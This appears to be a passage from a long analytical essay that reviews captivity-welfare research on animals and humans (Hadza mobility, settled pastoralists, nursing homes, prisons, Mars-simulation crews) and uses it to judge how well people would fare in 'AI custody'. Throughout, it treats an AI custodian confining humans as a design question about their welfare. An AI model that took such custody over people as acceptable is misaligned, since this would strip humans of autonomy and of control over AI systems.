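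*Effects of developmental history on the behavioural responses of European starlings* (Jayne, Feenders and Bateson, 2013) compared wild starlings hand-reared from about ten days old with starlings caught as juveniles. Every bird had wild parents, so breeding for captivity could not explain a difference between the groups. In the companion study by Feenders and Bateson (2013), stereotypic behaviour in laboratory cages developed mostly in the wild-caught birds. The hand-reared birds seemed less afraid of new things and less impulsive. They learned as fast as the others and were no more likely to repeat a response that had stopped working.

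Starlings hand-reared in captivity, then, coped better with cages than those caught in the wild, even though hand-rearing meant losing their parents. The experiments can't show whether growing up in captivity protected the hand-reared birds or capture harmed the wild-caught birds. None of the birds had severe, long-established stereotypic behaviour, so the researchers could not test whether such behaviour is associated with brain damage.

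### Early separation and barren rearing

Starlings need their parents for only a few weeks. Many mammals depend on their mothers for much longer and suffer more from losing them. In the 1960s the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues reared infant rhesus monkeys alone in bare cages. Monkeys isolated for their first six months or longer rocked, clutched themselves and shrank from others when they later had company. Many of the females went on to neglect or attack their first infants.

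Farms and laboratories rarely go to such extremes, but they often take young mammals from their mothers well before the two would part in the wild. In a 2008 review, Latham and Mason found that early separation tends to increase stereotypic behaviour. For example, mink taken from their mothers earlier are more likely to bite their own tails.

Barren surroundings can have lasting effects even when the mother is present. Jonathan Cooper, Frank Ödberg and Christine Nicol reported in 1996 that adding material to bank voles' bare cages reduced stereotypic behaviour in young adults but had much less effect in older ones, which had lived in bare cages for longer.

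### How far later improvement helps primates

Enrichment means adding something to an animal's life that should improve its welfare, such as a companion, a climbing frame, a puzzle or a training session. Duncan and Pillay (2025), in *A Metric-Based, Meta-Analytic Appraisal of Environmental Enrichment Efficacy in Captive Primates*, combined studies published up to the end of 2023 to find out which kinds help primates most. The studies had measured very different things, from hormones to hair-pulling, so Duncan and Pillay converted every result to the same simple score. A significant improvement counted as 1, a significant deterioration as −1, and anything else as 0. The index for each form of enrichment is the average of its scores:

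Efficacy index = sum of the scores ÷ number of measures

In their own example, enrichment reduces abnormal behaviour (1), increases friendly contact (1), leaves activity unchanged (0) and increases aggression (−1). The scores add up to 1, and dividing by the four measures gives an index of 0.25.

Training was the most beneficial kind of enrichment. It usually means rewarding an animal for performing an action, such as offering an arm for an injection. Training combines food, a problem to solve, friendly human attention and some control over what happens next, so we can't tell from this result which of these the animals had been missing. Primates that lived alone gained the most from enrichment, but they also had the most room for improvement, and even after a large gain they may still be worse off than primates in groups.

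Enrichment does not always work. The same feeding devices reduced stereotypic behaviour in brown lemurs and increased it in mona monkeys. Recordings of rainforest sounds helped gorillas at one institution, had mixed effects at another and made no noticeable difference at a third. Duncan and Pillay conclude that no single programme suits every primate and criticise the common practice of choosing enrichment by trial and error.

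The index ignores the size of an effect. A puzzle that ends an ape's pacing and one that reduces it by a tenth both score 1, as long as both changes are statistically significant. Small studies often miss real effects, and each miss scores 0, so the index may underrate kinds of enrichment that researchers have tested on only a few animals.

Duncan and Pillay also sorted the studies by species, housing, company and type of enrichment, but not by how the animals had grown up. Their averages therefore combine primates raised by their mothers with any that people had reared by hand or in isolation. An adult that spent its infancy alone might benefit from enrichment as much as the average primate or as little as the older voles, and its keeper could find out only by trying it.

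## Placing humans on the animal risk factors

A zoo offered a species that nobody has kept before can compare how the animal lives in the wild with the traits that predicted trouble in other species. We can do the same for humans once we decide which humans to treat as the wild population. Marlowe (2005), in *Hunter-Gatherers and Human Evolution*, argues for foragers, who live by hunting, gathering and fishing, because their way of life is closer than farming to the one that shaped our species. Most foragers on record had bows and many traded for iron, so they are not equivalent to Stone Age people. Marlowe therefore gives separate figures for warm-climate foragers without horses, who probably most closely resemble early modern humans in Africa.

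| Trait | Human value | Predicted effect of captivity | Strength of the animal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of life | Slow: first child at about 19, then one every three years or so | Little gain in adult lifespan | Fair in mammals, but some slow species have gained a lot under newer care |
| Itinerant lifestyle | Mobile: camps typically move seven times a year | Worse | Good in carnivores, partial in primates, absent in hoofed mammals and parrots |
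| Diet and food handling | Omnivorous, with foods that need digging, hunting, pounding or cooking | Worse if food arrives ready to eat | Fair for browsing in hoofed mammals, weaker for food handling in parrots |
| Brain size | Very large for the body | Worse | Good in parrots, absent in carnivores, untested in primates |
| Boldness and flexibility | Very flexible; boldness varies from person to person | Better | Mostly conjecture |

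### Slow lives, hard-won food and large brains

In the comparison of 59 mammals, slow-living species gained little adult lifespan from a zoo's protection. Humans live slowly too, as elephants do, but the comparison did not count deaths in the first year. In the typical forager group in Marlowe's sample, 21% of infants die before their first birthday and 45% of children before they are 15, so humans had much more to gain from protection than their pace of life alone suggests. In rich countries, vaccines, clean water and steady food have already prevented most of these deaths, which would leave fewer for an AI custodian to prevent. The fair comparison for people in custody would be with free people who have modern medicine, because a comparison with foragers would credit the custodian with gains that doctors and engineers had already made.

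Warm-climate foragers gather about half of their food, hunt a quarter and fish for most of the rest. Much of it takes work to get and prepare. The Hadza, foragers in northern Tanzania, seldom have food stored at home, so nearly every adult goes out to find food each day. If parrots are a guide, people might miss this work when someone else does it for them. However, hundreds of millions of people already buy food that needs almost no handling, and they have more other uses for their hands and minds than a parrot with a dish of pellets does. The parrot study also found no effect of a varied diet, so being omnivorous should neither protect people nor endanger them.

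Parrot species with larger brains show more repetitive behaviour in captivity. Researchers have not tested this link in primates, and it did not hold in carnivores, which are more closely related to us than parrots are. If it did hold in primates, humans would be among the species most at risk, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

Humans are clearly flexible, since foragers have lived everywhere from rainforests to the Arctic, but nobody has shown that flexibility helps animals in captivity. Nobody has measured boldness in a way that would allow a comparison between people and zebras.

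### The travel ratio of the Hadza

The best-supported risk factor for carnivores is a low ratio of daily travel to the circumference of the annual range, treated as a circle. For *Gendered movement ecology and landscape use in Hadza hunter-gatherers*, Wood, Harris and colleagues (2021) gave satellite trackers to 179 Hadza and recorded 2,078 days of walking. Daily travel averaged 7.6 km for women and 12.9 km for men.

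The annual range is harder to establish. *The Lifeways of Hunter-Gatherers* (Kelly, 2013) lists 2,520 square kilometres for the Hadza. A circle of that area has a circumference of 178 km, so the ratio is 7.6 ÷ 178, or 0.04, for women and 12.9 ÷ 178, or 0.07, for men. Bandeli and colleagues calculated 0.04 for giant pandas and 0.08 for wolves, so on these figures the Hadza are among the more itinerant animals.

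But the figure of 2,520 may cover more ground than any one person uses in a year. Kelly pieced together many of the book's figures from indirect remarks by anthropologists, and Hadza can move freely from one camp to another, which makes it hard to say where one group's land ends. The table shows what happens to the ratio with other estimates:

| Estimate of annual range | Area (km²) | Circumference (km) | Ratio, women | Ratio, men |
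|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly's main Hadza figure | 2,520 | 178 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Land within 5 km of 6.5 camps | 510 | 80 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Marlowe's median for warm-climate foragers | 175 | 47 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Kelly's second Hadza figure | 78 | 31 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

The second row is a rough estimate for a group that uses 6.5 camps a year and never returns to the same ground. Hadza generally look for roots within 5 km of camp, so each camp covers 78.5 square kilometres. That radius suits women better than men, who walk further. The number of camps is also uncertain. Kelly's main entry has the Hadza moving 27 times a year, while a second entry gives an average of 6.5. *Evidence against the "anomalous-is-bad" stereotype in Hadza hunter gatherers* reports a move every six to eight weeks, which fits the lower number better.

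Marlowe's 175 square kilometres is a minimum, because it is each people's territory divided by its number of local groups, which assumes that neighbouring groups never share land. The last figure, 78, is almost certainly too small. It may be the area around a single camp, or it may be a distance entered in the wrong column, since 6.5 moves of 12 km total 78 km.

Because the ratio depends on the square root of the area, a range four times as large only halves it. The daily distance has a more direct effect. Older figures that Kelly quotes for Hadza on foraging trips, 5.5 km for women and 8.3 km for men, would lower every ratio in the table by about a third. The ratios would then run from 0.03, below the giant panda's, to 0.41, above the American mink's 0.36. Every estimate is far below the red fox's 1.17, and all except the doubtful last row are below the mink's. Excluding that row, Hadza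 are more itinerant than the two carnivores that people most often farm for fur, but whether they are as itinerant as wolves depends on which range we believe.

Foragers' camp moves provide a partial check, because their total length can replace the circumference in the ratio. Hamilton, Lobo and colleagues (2016), in *The ecological and evolutionary energetics of hunter‐gatherer residential mobility*, found that foragers move camp roughly 160 to 175 km a year on average, about as far as a 60 kg mammal would be expected to migrate. That gives an adult who walks 11 km a day a ratio of 0.06 or 0.07. Kelly's two entries for the Hadza imply 216 km and 78 km of camp moves, which give ratios of 0.05 and 0.14. These can't be compared exactly with the carnivores' ratios, which all use the circle, but they make the upper end of the table look less likely.

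Ranging widely seems to be more distinctive of humans than walking far each day. *Beyond the here and now* (Wood, Raichlen and colleagues, 2024) compared the Hadza with olive baboons in Kenya. The baboons walked 10.6 km a day, almost as far as Hadza adults, but none got more than 2.1 km from where it had started that morning, while one Hadza got 12.8 km away. Chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast keep a range of about 28 square kilometres for most of their lives. Mbendjele women, who forage in the Congo rainforest, walk about as far in a day as these chimpanzees but may use 790 square kilometres in a lifetime, according to *Travel linearity and speed of human foragers and chimpanzees*.

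But no single ratio could describe the whole species. Kelly's table lists 8 square kilometres for inland Andaman Islanders and nearly 62,000 for the Crow of North America, who hunted bison on horseback. About a quarter of the peoples in Marlowe's sample hardly moved, and most of these were fishers on the rich salmon coasts of the Pacific Northwest. Marlowe remarks that human societies differ in behaviour as much as separate species do.

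### Why the carnivore line can't forecast a primate

The line fitted to 19 carnivore species describes how they differ in the time they spend pacing, and it cannot predict how a primate will fare. Primates may have a different baseline, respond to a different feature of travel or show distress in another way. Wide ranging failed as a predictor in hoofed mammals and parrots, which shows that such a pattern need not carry over from one order to another. Putting a human ratio of 0.06 on the line would therefore produce a meaningless percentage of the day spent pacing.

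Primates are more closely related to humans than carnivores are, but the evidence from them is no easier to apply. In the Israeli zoos, primates from species with long daily journeys tended to pace more, and Hadza walk two or three times as far in a day as chimpanzees. By that rule, humans are at risk because they walk a lot. The carnivore rule also puts humans at risk, but because each day's walk is short compared with the size of their range, so the two rules suggest different remedies.

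If people needed long walks for their own sake, many would already be in difficulty. In a survey of more than 700,000 smartphone users in 111 countries that Wood's team used for comparison, men averaged 5,332 steps a day and women 4,064. Hadza men took over 18,000 and Hadza women almost 11,000. The smartphone users may well be less healthy because they walk less, but most can still decide where to go, and the carnivore results suggest that this choice could matter more than the distance.

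### When herders settle

East African herders provide a more direct test of whether a mobile past makes staying in one place harmful, because some have settled while their relatives have kept moving with their herds. If it does, the settled families should be worse off.

The anthropologists Elliot Fratkin and Eric Roth and the physician Martha Nathan compared settled and nomadic communities of the Rendille and the Ariaal, two neighbouring peoples in northern Kenya. Settled Rendille children were shorter than those in herding communities, which *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* attributes partly to drinking less milk. Milk can supply more than half of the energy in a Rendille herder's diet. Diarrhoea and chest infections were also more common in the settlements and may also have slowed the children's growth. *Determinants of undernutrition among settled pastoralists' children aged 6–59 months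 in Kenya* (Adongo, Matofari and Mbuthia, 2024) reports that undernutrition remains common among settled herding families in Marsabit, the county where many Rendille live.

The result was less clear in Ethiopia. *Sedentarization and Child Health* (Keestra, Kabalo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2013 measurements of 106 Bodi children under five. The government had forced about half of their families into planned villages 6 to 18 months earlier, while the others still lived in cattle camps.

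| Measure | Settled villages | Cattle camps |
|---|---|---|
| Children short for their age | 29.8% | 33.3% |
| Children underweight for their age | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| Children thin for their height | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Households whose young children had animal milk in the past day | 66% | 89% |
| Households with diarrhoea in the past month | 60% | 34% |

Only the differences in milk and diarrhoea were statistically significant. The figures for thinness come from five children in the villages and two in the camps, so they could easily be due to chance. A year is a short time for a change in diet to affect height, and the villagers received food aid, which may have hidden some of the harm. Families moved in and out of the villages as food and work came and went. The government abandoned the project within five years because of poor land, bad irrigation and fighting between groups.

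These studies give some evidence that settling harms mobile people, but little that people need to roam. Settlement took away milk and exposed children to more infection, and a competent keeper could prevent both. Sugar plantations had also taken land from the Bodi, and a dam had stopped the annual flood, so their villages differed from the cattle camps in much more than movement. None of these studies measured boredom, frustration or a wish to leave, so they can't show whether settled children missed the herding life, however well or badly they grew.

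### A gene variant in Ariaal men

If some people inherit a temperament that suits a nomadic life, settling might harm them more than it harms others. Eisenberg, Campbell and colleagues looked for such an effect in 152 Ariaal men, 65 nomadic and 87 from a community that had settled about 35 years earlier (*Dopamine receptor genetic polymorphisms and body composition in undernourished pastoralists*, 2008). They tested the men for 7R, a variant of the DRD4 gene, which encodes a brain receptor for dopamine, a chemical involved in reward and attention. Earlier studies had found 7R more often in nomadic populations and linked it to impulsiveness and a liking for novelty.

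The team compared the men's body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. An index below 18.5 counts as underweight, and the average Ariaal man's was lower than that.

| Copies of 7R | Settled men | Nomadic men |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 (54 men) | 17.3 (45 men) |
| One | 17.7 (30 men) | 18.0 (17 men) |
| Two | 16.8 (3 men) | 18.1 (3 men) |

Men with the variant were better nourished than men without it among nomads, but worse nourished among settled people. The difference in each group was about 2 kg for a man of average height, mostly in muscle, bone and organs rather than fat. Eisenberg and colleagues suggest that a restless, unpredictable man might be good at finding food or scaring off cattle raiders, but less good at farming and trading. They did not measure the men's behaviour, so this explanation is a guess.

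The result depends on 20 nomadic carriers, only three of whom had two copies. The variant was also about equally common in the two communities, but one had been settled for only 35 years and they still intermarried, so no difference would have had time to build up. Researchers in the 1990s and 2000s reported many similar links between single genes and behaviour in small samples, and most disappeared in larger ones. Four earlier groups of people had shown a link between height and another dopamine-receptor gene, DRD2, but the Ariaal study did not find it. Most behavioural traits depend on thousands of genes with tiny effects, so a single gene is unlikely to determine who can bear to stay in one place.

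The study's idea that the same temperament could help in one setting and hurt in another is still worth keeping, and confidence seems to work this way in macaques. If the idea is right, neither nomads nor settled people, as a group, would be better suited to custody. But nobody should use a DRD4 test to predict which individuals would cope.

### *The Human Zoo*

Desmond Morris had already compared people with captive animals in *The Human Zoo* (1969). Morris objected to calling the city a concrete jungle, arguing that animals in the wild do not normally mutilate themselves, attack their young, develop stomach ulcers or grow fat, while zoo animals and people in cities do all of these things. Morris's explanation was that humans evolved in small tribes where everyone knew everyone else, and that evolution had not prepared them to live among so many strangers. Morris also thought that people,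 like other opportunistic animals, suffer when they have too little to do, and that they invent hobbies, quarrels and problems to compensate.

Part of this fits what anthropologists have since found. The typical camp in Marlowe's warm-climate sample has 26 people, and Hadza say there is less bickering in small camps than in large ones. Hadza who tire of the people in their camp can also move to another, which few zoo animals can do.

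But a city has no keeper. Its residents choose their work, friends and partners within the limits of money and law, and many moved there from villages. They are not captive by the definition used for animals, so we can't learn from their troubles what captivity does to people. Morris also made wild animals look healthier than they are. Male lions and langur monkeys often kill infants when they take over a group, and field biologists seldom find sick animals before predators or starvation kill them. His case is also incomplete by the measures welfare scientists now use, because a child in a modern city is far more likely to survive to adulthood than a child in a foraging camp. The book picked out the problems that cities and zoos share but had no fair comparison of how common each one was in free-living people.

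Cristofari and colleagues make a narrower, testable version of the argument by comparing zoo penguins with people who live a Western lifestyle. After adjusting for each species' lifespan, they consider the penguins' extra ageing comparable to the gap between human smokers and non-smokers. But the parallel concerns food and exercise, and people can overeat and sit too long without anyone controlling their lives.

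### Human self-domestication

Richard Wrangham and other anthropologists have revived another old idea, that humans domesticated themselves. Wrangham argues that people in early societies joined forces to kill violent bullies, so over many generations calmer people left more descendants. Supporters point out that modern humans have smaller faces and lighter brow ridges than earlier humans, much as dogs have shorter snouts than wolves. They also cite an experiment that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959. His team bred only the tamest foxes, and within a few decades had animals that sought out human company, some with floppy ears or patches of white fur.

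If this is right, humans might adapt to custody as cattle do, and more easily than zebras. There are several reasons for doubt. The Siberian foxes came from fur-farm stock that had already been bred for decades, and some of the supposed signs of tameness were present before the experiment began. Human faces might have become smaller because cooked food needs less chewing. And mink and sows show that animals bred for life with humans can do badly in the conditions humans keep them in.

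The larger problem is that the proposed cause of human gentleness would also have made people harder to rule. Foragers tend to lack the rank order that, in Jared Diamond's view, makes animals easier to domesticate. Marlowe describes the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's idea of a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which group members act together to stop anyone from ruling them. If humans became gentler because they ganged up on would-be tyrants, evolution would have favoured people who tolerate their equals but resist anyone who tries to control them. Such people might live peacefully with one another in AI custody while strongly resenting the custodian.

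### Why the traits conflict

Flexibility seems to protect humans, while their large brains and mobile past seem to put them at risk. These traits probably have a shared history. A forager who keeps moving has to learn where food is, remember it, talk about it and adapt when it runs out. The same abilities that let people cope with almost any habitat may make an unchanging one hard to bear. Mason's idea that adaptable species do well in captivity and Morris's that opportunists grow restless there could both be true of humans, who might adapt well in the early weeks in a new place but grow restless in the years that follow.

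A slow pace of life also adds to the difficulty, because it limits how much protection can lengthen adult life and gives any harm decades to build up, though it does not itself make people unhappy in captivity. A custodian would have to wait about 80 years to learn how a whole human life under its care turns out, and by then its methods would have changed.

We also can't add up the rows of the table and go with the majority, because they rest on different kinds of evidence, such as mammal lifespans, pacing in carnivores and bar-biting in parrots. Nobody knows how much flexibility would offset the risk from a large brain. The risky traits also overlap so much in humans that they may amount to one risk counted several times. Each would matter less if custody left people free to move house, do difficult work and make real decisions, and more if it fed them well and decided everything for them.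 The human evidence on that point comes from people in institutions.

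## Finding which people do well in institutions and confined crews

In care homes, prisons, children's institutions and simulated spacecraft, other people decide where the occupants live, what they eat and who they live with. These settings are the closest human counterpart to captivity that researchers have studied in detail, but the people in them already differ from the general population when they arrive. Frail people move into care homes, courts send people to prison for crimes, and space agencies choose healthy, even-tempered volunteers. Any comparison therefore has to allow for how people came to be there.

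### Who moves into a care home

About 10 to 15% of older adults have depression, and in some places the rate is about four times as high in care homes as in the community, according to *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences* (Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). Illness or failing memory could cause both the depression and the move into a care home, so the difference doesn't show that care homes make people depressed.

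*Better off at home?*, a Dutch study by Bakx, Wouterse and colleagues, avoided this problem. In the Netherlands, older people who apply for a nursing home are randomly assigned an assessor, who decides whether they qualify, and some assessors are stricter than others. The study compared the lenient assessors' applicants with the strict assessors'. The two groups were equally ill to begin with, so if more of the lenient assessors' applicants had died, the admissions would have been the cause. On average, eligibility for a nursing home made no difference to mortality, but the effect varied considerably from person to person. The method measures the effect only for borderline applicants, because every assessor would approve the frailest people and reject the fittest.

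The first months in an institution seem to be the hardest. *Changes in cognitive functioning and quality of life after relocation* (Verspeek, Haas and colleagues, 2025) followed 47 people with an average age of 86 who had just moved into nursing homes in Geneva. Between the first month and the third, their average loneliness rose from 0.62 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the number of word pairs they could recall immediately fell from 2.9 to 2.2 out of eight. At six months, both scores were still slightly worse than in the first month, but not significantly so. Depressive symptoms and sense of purpose hardly changed. Visits from friends and taking part in activities were associated with how loneliness and short-term memory changed, but visits from children were not.

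The study had no comparison group of people who stayed at home, and more than half of the 110 people the researchers approached were not in the final sample. The first interview took place about 13 days after the move, too late to detect any immediate shock.

### When a place demands too much or too little

In 1973 the American ageing researchers Powell Lawton and Lucille Nahemow proposed that well-being depends on how well a person's competence matches the demands of their surroundings. They called these demands environmental press. Competence includes health, senses, movement and thinking. When demands match competence, a person is at what *Environmental audit scoring evaluation* calls their adaptation level. Small increases or decreases in demands then do no harm, but large ones make people unhappy and less able to function.

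If a man who can cook, shop and manage his money moves into a home where the staff do all three, the demands on him drop far below what he can handle. The model predicts that he will do badly even if the staff are kind and the food is good. The same home might be a relief to someone who can no longer cook. *Associations between nursing home leadership turnover and resident satisfaction* describes the two kinds of mismatch as being overchallenged and being bored.

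The model also predicts that surroundings matter more to people with less competence, because they are less able to adapt. Lawton later added that older people change their surroundings to suit themselves, for example by rearranging a room or moving house. Wahl and Oswald (2010), in *Environmental Perspectives on Ageing*, describe people with severe sight loss who use less of their homes and feel more in control of the part they still use.

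Wahl and Oswald report considerable but inconsistent support for the model. In a review of studies published between 1997 and 2006, 21 studies found at least some link between hazards or barriers in the home and disability or falls, and four did not. The links were strongest when researchers compared the barriers with each person's abilities instead of only counting them. But nearly all of this evidence comes from people living in their own homes, and it concerns whether a place can be too demanding. The best-known evidence for the claim that too little demand is harmful comes from two experiments in the 1970s.

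### Two experiments on control

In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested whether nursing home residents decline partly because they have almost no decisions to make. The manager of a home in Connecticut told the residents of one floor that they were responsible for themselves, let them choose a plant to look after and asked which night they wanted to see a film. On another floor, he stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents. Those residents also got plants, but the nurses watered them, and the staff chose the film night.

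After three weeks, the residents with more responsibility were happier and more active. Eighteen months later, 7 of these 47 residents had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the other floor. Chance alone would produce a gap that large almost one time in ten, though textbooks often cite these deaths. The researchers also assigned treatments to whole floors, so one excellent nurse could account for some of the difference.

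Richard Schulz assigned each of about 40 retirement home residents at random to one of four groups. Students visited three of the groups for two months. In the first, residents decided when the student came and how long the visit lasted. In the second, they only knew in advance when to expect the student, and in the third, the student came unannounced. The fourth group had no visits. Residents who could control or predict the visits did better than the others, and control had no clear advantage over prediction.

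Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) then checked on the residents two to three and a half years after the visits ended. The two groups that had benefited had declined steeply, while the other two had remained stable. The groups were so small that one or two illnesses could have affected the result. If the reversal was real, those residents may have declined because they had come to rely on something they then lost. A temporary improvement may therefore be worse for some people than none. Langer and Rodin's residents could keep making decisions after the experiment, which might explain why they did not decline in the same way.

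### Whether everyone wants control

If well-being depends on how well a place suits a person, more control should mainly help people who want it. *Control and the Elderly* (Wallace and Bergeman, 1997) measured the gap between how much control older people felt they had and how much they wanted. The gap predicted depression but not life satisfaction, and its link with self-rated health did not reach statistical significance.

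Brian O'Connor and Robert Vallerand found clearer support in nursing homes in 1994. Residents who mostly did things out of interest or choice were better adjusted in homes that offered more freedom. Those who mostly acted under pressure, or saw little point in what they did, were better adjusted in more restrictive homes. This doesn't show that restriction is good for the second group in the long run, since years without choice might have made them passive.

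Happy residents may also report more freedom than unhappy ones in the same home. Philippe and Vallerand (2008), in *Actual environments do affect motivation and psychological adjustment*, avoided this problem by asking the head nurses of 11 homes about 13 features, such as whether residents could choose when to have lunch, keep a pet or decorate their rooms. Three psychologists then rated each home from 1 to 9 for how much it supported residents' autonomy, with scores from 3.3 to 6.9. Residents of homes rated higher felt freer, and those who felt freer were more likely a year later to do things by choice or for pleasure. This predicted an improvement in their psychological adjustment since the start of the study. However, a third of the 126 residents dropped out, and those who did had been less satisfied with life. Contented, independent people may also have chosen the freer homes.

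Bradshaw and colleagues combined the results of many such studies. In 18 of them, residents who experienced more autonomy had better well-being. The correlation was 0.33, so autonomy accounted for about 11% of the differences in their well-being. The link did not vary clearly with age, sex or country. Feeling controlled had a weaker correlation with well-being, of −0.16, based on only eight studies, six of them French. It was linked to worse psychological well-being but not to worse physical health, so a home could restrict its residents heavily without any effect on their medical records.

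The harm associated with control was greater in samples with more men, and by the model's estimate was about zero in all-female samples. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that men may feel the loss of status more. But this comparison is between studies, not between men and women in the same home, and the studies with more men may have differed in other ways. Nearly all the evidence is correlational. The review found only two randomised trials, both of programmes designed to give residents more autonomy. One programme reduced anxiety and the other increased physical activity.

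Residents want more than control. In interviews that Bradshaw and colleagues reviewed, people objected to rules about when to use the toilet or go to bed, but some were glad to give up cooking because they had chosen to. *Autonomy, quality of care, life satisfaction, and depressive symptoms* found that among Polish residents, life satisfaction had a correlation of 0.43 with privacy and 0.42 with regular contact with family and loved ones, but only 0.23 with influence over how they spent the day. *Environmental quality, functional control, and social design as determinants of perceived comfort* found that in Chinese retirement communities, control over the physical surroundings had no significant effect on well-being, but spaces designed for company did.

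Some people also cope by changing what they want. *Acceptance predicts satisfaction in later life* (PsyPost, 2013) describes a study in which Jaclyn Broadbent and colleagues compared 101 older Australians in residential care with 101 living in the community. Satisfaction was more closely linked to primary control (changing one's circumstances) in the community than in care, and more closely linked to secondary control (adjusting to one's circumstances) in care than in the community. Acceptance may therefore help people who can't change their situation, though those who were already content may have found it easier to accept.

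*Factors associated with adaptation level in the older adult residential care facilities* links how well older people in China adapt to residential care with their social support, life satisfaction and depression. These factors are hard to separate from adaptation itself, since someone who is miserable in a home will probably score badly on all of them.

### What prisoners bring with them

Researchers have two main explanations for why some prisoners adjust badly. In the importation model, the cause is something prisoners bring with them, such as their personality, youth or criminal past. In the deprivation model, the cause is the loss of liberty, goods and services. *A Person-Centered Approach to Prison Behavior Based on Officers’ Observations* adds a third, the situational model, which concerns how the prison is run, including its buildings and staffing.

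Gonçalves, Gonçalves and colleagues (2014) combined 90 studies of male prisoners. The strongest personal predictors of rule-breaking were earlier misconduct in prison, aggressiveness, impulsiveness, antisocial traits, a high official risk rating and youth. Prisoners also broke more rules in prisons with more gang activity, so explanations based on the prisoner and on the prison both have some support. Earlier misconduct is the least informative of these predictors because it shows only that people who broke rules before tend to break them again.

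Rule-breaking is a poor measure of how a prisoner feels. Guards write up a man who shouts at them but not one who lies on his bunk in despair, much as an observer who counts only pacing will miss a mouse that lies awake and motionless. Disciplinary records also depend on how strictly the guards enforce the rules.

Suicide is a more direct sign of distress. *High Quality of Life Reduces Depression, Hopelessness, and Suicide Ideations in Patients* gives yearly suicide rates per 100,000 of 17.7 for men in Germany as a whole, 103 for male prisoners and 163 for male patients in secure psychiatric hospitals. The prisoners' rate is almost six times that of men in general, but many prisoners were already vulnerable before their arrest. Factors such as mental illness and a tendency to violence raise the risk both inside and outside prison. The even higher rate in secure hospitals, which admit people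 because they are mentally ill, also fits the importation model. To find out how much prison adds to the risk, researchers would have to compare prisoners with free men who have similar histories.

Studies that follow prisoners over time can help separate the two explanations. *Pareto in Prison* explains that a one-time survey can't do this, because it doesn't show how each person's behaviour changes during a sentence. *Pre-Prison and Indigenous Predictors of Institutional Misconduct* (2023) tracked 114 men and women for 34 months and found only partial support for the theories. In 2014 Julian Walker and colleagues reviewed studies of prisoners' mental health over time and found that symptoms tended to be worst soon after arrival and then ease. New residents of the Geneva nursing homes, by contrast, were lonelier at three months than in the first month.

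The deprivation model is better supported when conditions are extreme. *The Psychological Effects of Imprisonment* reports consistent evidence that solitary confinement severely harms mental and physical health. Selection still plays some part, because staff often isolate prisoners who are already disturbed or violent.

### Six men on a simulated trip to Mars

Confined crews have the opposite selection problem from prisons, since agencies screen out people who seem likely to cope badly. On 3 June 2010, six men aged 27 to 38 entered a sealed 550-cubic-metre set of rooms in Moscow for a 520-day simulated flight to Mars. Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, gave them weekly questionnaires and tracked their sleep with wrist monitors. The men had trained together, had similar educations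 and careers, and could leave at any time, though none did.

The crew did well on average, with a mean depression score of 2.2 out of 100, but the men differed widely, as the table shows. All scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column gives each man's tendency before the mission to present himself in a flattering light.

| Man | Depression | Stress | Vigour | Sleep | Flattering self-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
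| A | 0 | 0 | 41 | Slept at night and again by day | 81 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 49 | Drifted to a 25-hour cycle | 69 |
| C | 0 | 22 | 77 | No change | 56 |
| D | 0.4 | 1 | 72 | No change | 56 |
| E | 12 | 31 | 22 | Poor quality | 25 |
| F | 0.5 | 32 | 29 | Worsening insomnia | 81 |

Man E reported some symptoms of depression in 93% of weeks, though they reached mild or moderate levels in only 8 of the 74 weeks. Man F slept about six and a half hours a day and made most of the crew's errors on a test of alertness. Basner and colleagues concluded that only C and D had neither disturbed behaviour nor psychological distress. But C rated himself almost as tired as F, so perhaps only D had no trouble.

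Man E may not have been the only one who felt low. He was the least inclined to flatter himself, whereas A, who reported no depression or stress in 17 months, was one of the two most inclined to. An agency that selected crews by questionnaire alone might reject the honest man and accept one who hid his problems. The wrist monitor data were harder to distort and showed that A and B had drifted from the others' routine. For a total of 20% of the mission, they were asleep while the rest of the crew was awake, or the reverse.

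On average, stable differences between the men accounted for 55% of the variation in their answers. Basner and colleagues take this to mean that the reactions reflected lasting traits, and that much shorter tests might reveal who is vulnerable. But nobody compared the men's moods on the mission with their moods over a long period of normal life beforehand, so a quarrel or a bad night's sleep early on could also have started a problem that persisted. The paper shows that people react differently to the same conditions, but it reveals little about which people will do well because the researchers protected the men's identities by not linking the results to age, nationality or role.

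Most conflicts were with the people in charge. The crew reported 41 with mission control and only 8 with one another, and E and F reported 85% of the total. Conflicts with mission control peaked around the simulated landing, when the two sides also communicated most. Basner and colleagues suggest that giving crews more autonomy might reduce friction. They also warn of monotony, because the men rated their workload much lower after the first quarter of the mission. Lawton and Nahemow predicted this kind of mismatch for capable people with too little to do.

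A smaller Chinese experiment had a similar result. Four people spent 180 days in a sealed habitat, and *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* reports that one had an average stress score of 3.4, compared with 1.6 for the other three. His stress and anxiety fell after he came out, so confinement probably caused part of his distress, but this doesn't explain why he reacted more strongly than the others.

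### Winter crews in Antarctica

Winter crews at Antarctic stations can't easily leave. In 2008 Lawrence Palinkas and Peter Suedfeld reviewed research on polar expeditions and estimated that about 5% of members develop a psychiatric disorder. Many others sleep badly or quarrel, but some come home more confident.

Emotionally stable people tend to do better on these stations. In a 2000 study of French stations, Elisabeth Rosnet and colleagues found that extraverted and assertive people adapted less well, perhaps because a small, dark station has few new people to meet and little for an assertive person to change. Extraverted gorillas in zoos lived longer, so whether extraversion helps or hurts may depend on the setting.

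Coping also changes over the winter. Gro Sandal and colleagues (2018) followed 27 people in two crews at Concordia, a French and Italian station, for about ten months each. Around midwinter, crew members used fewer coping strategies of every kind, including solving problems and avoiding them. Sandal's team called this "psychological hibernation" and suggested that it might be a way to cope. The decline could also reflect exhaustion, or boredom with a questionnaire that the crew filled in nine times.

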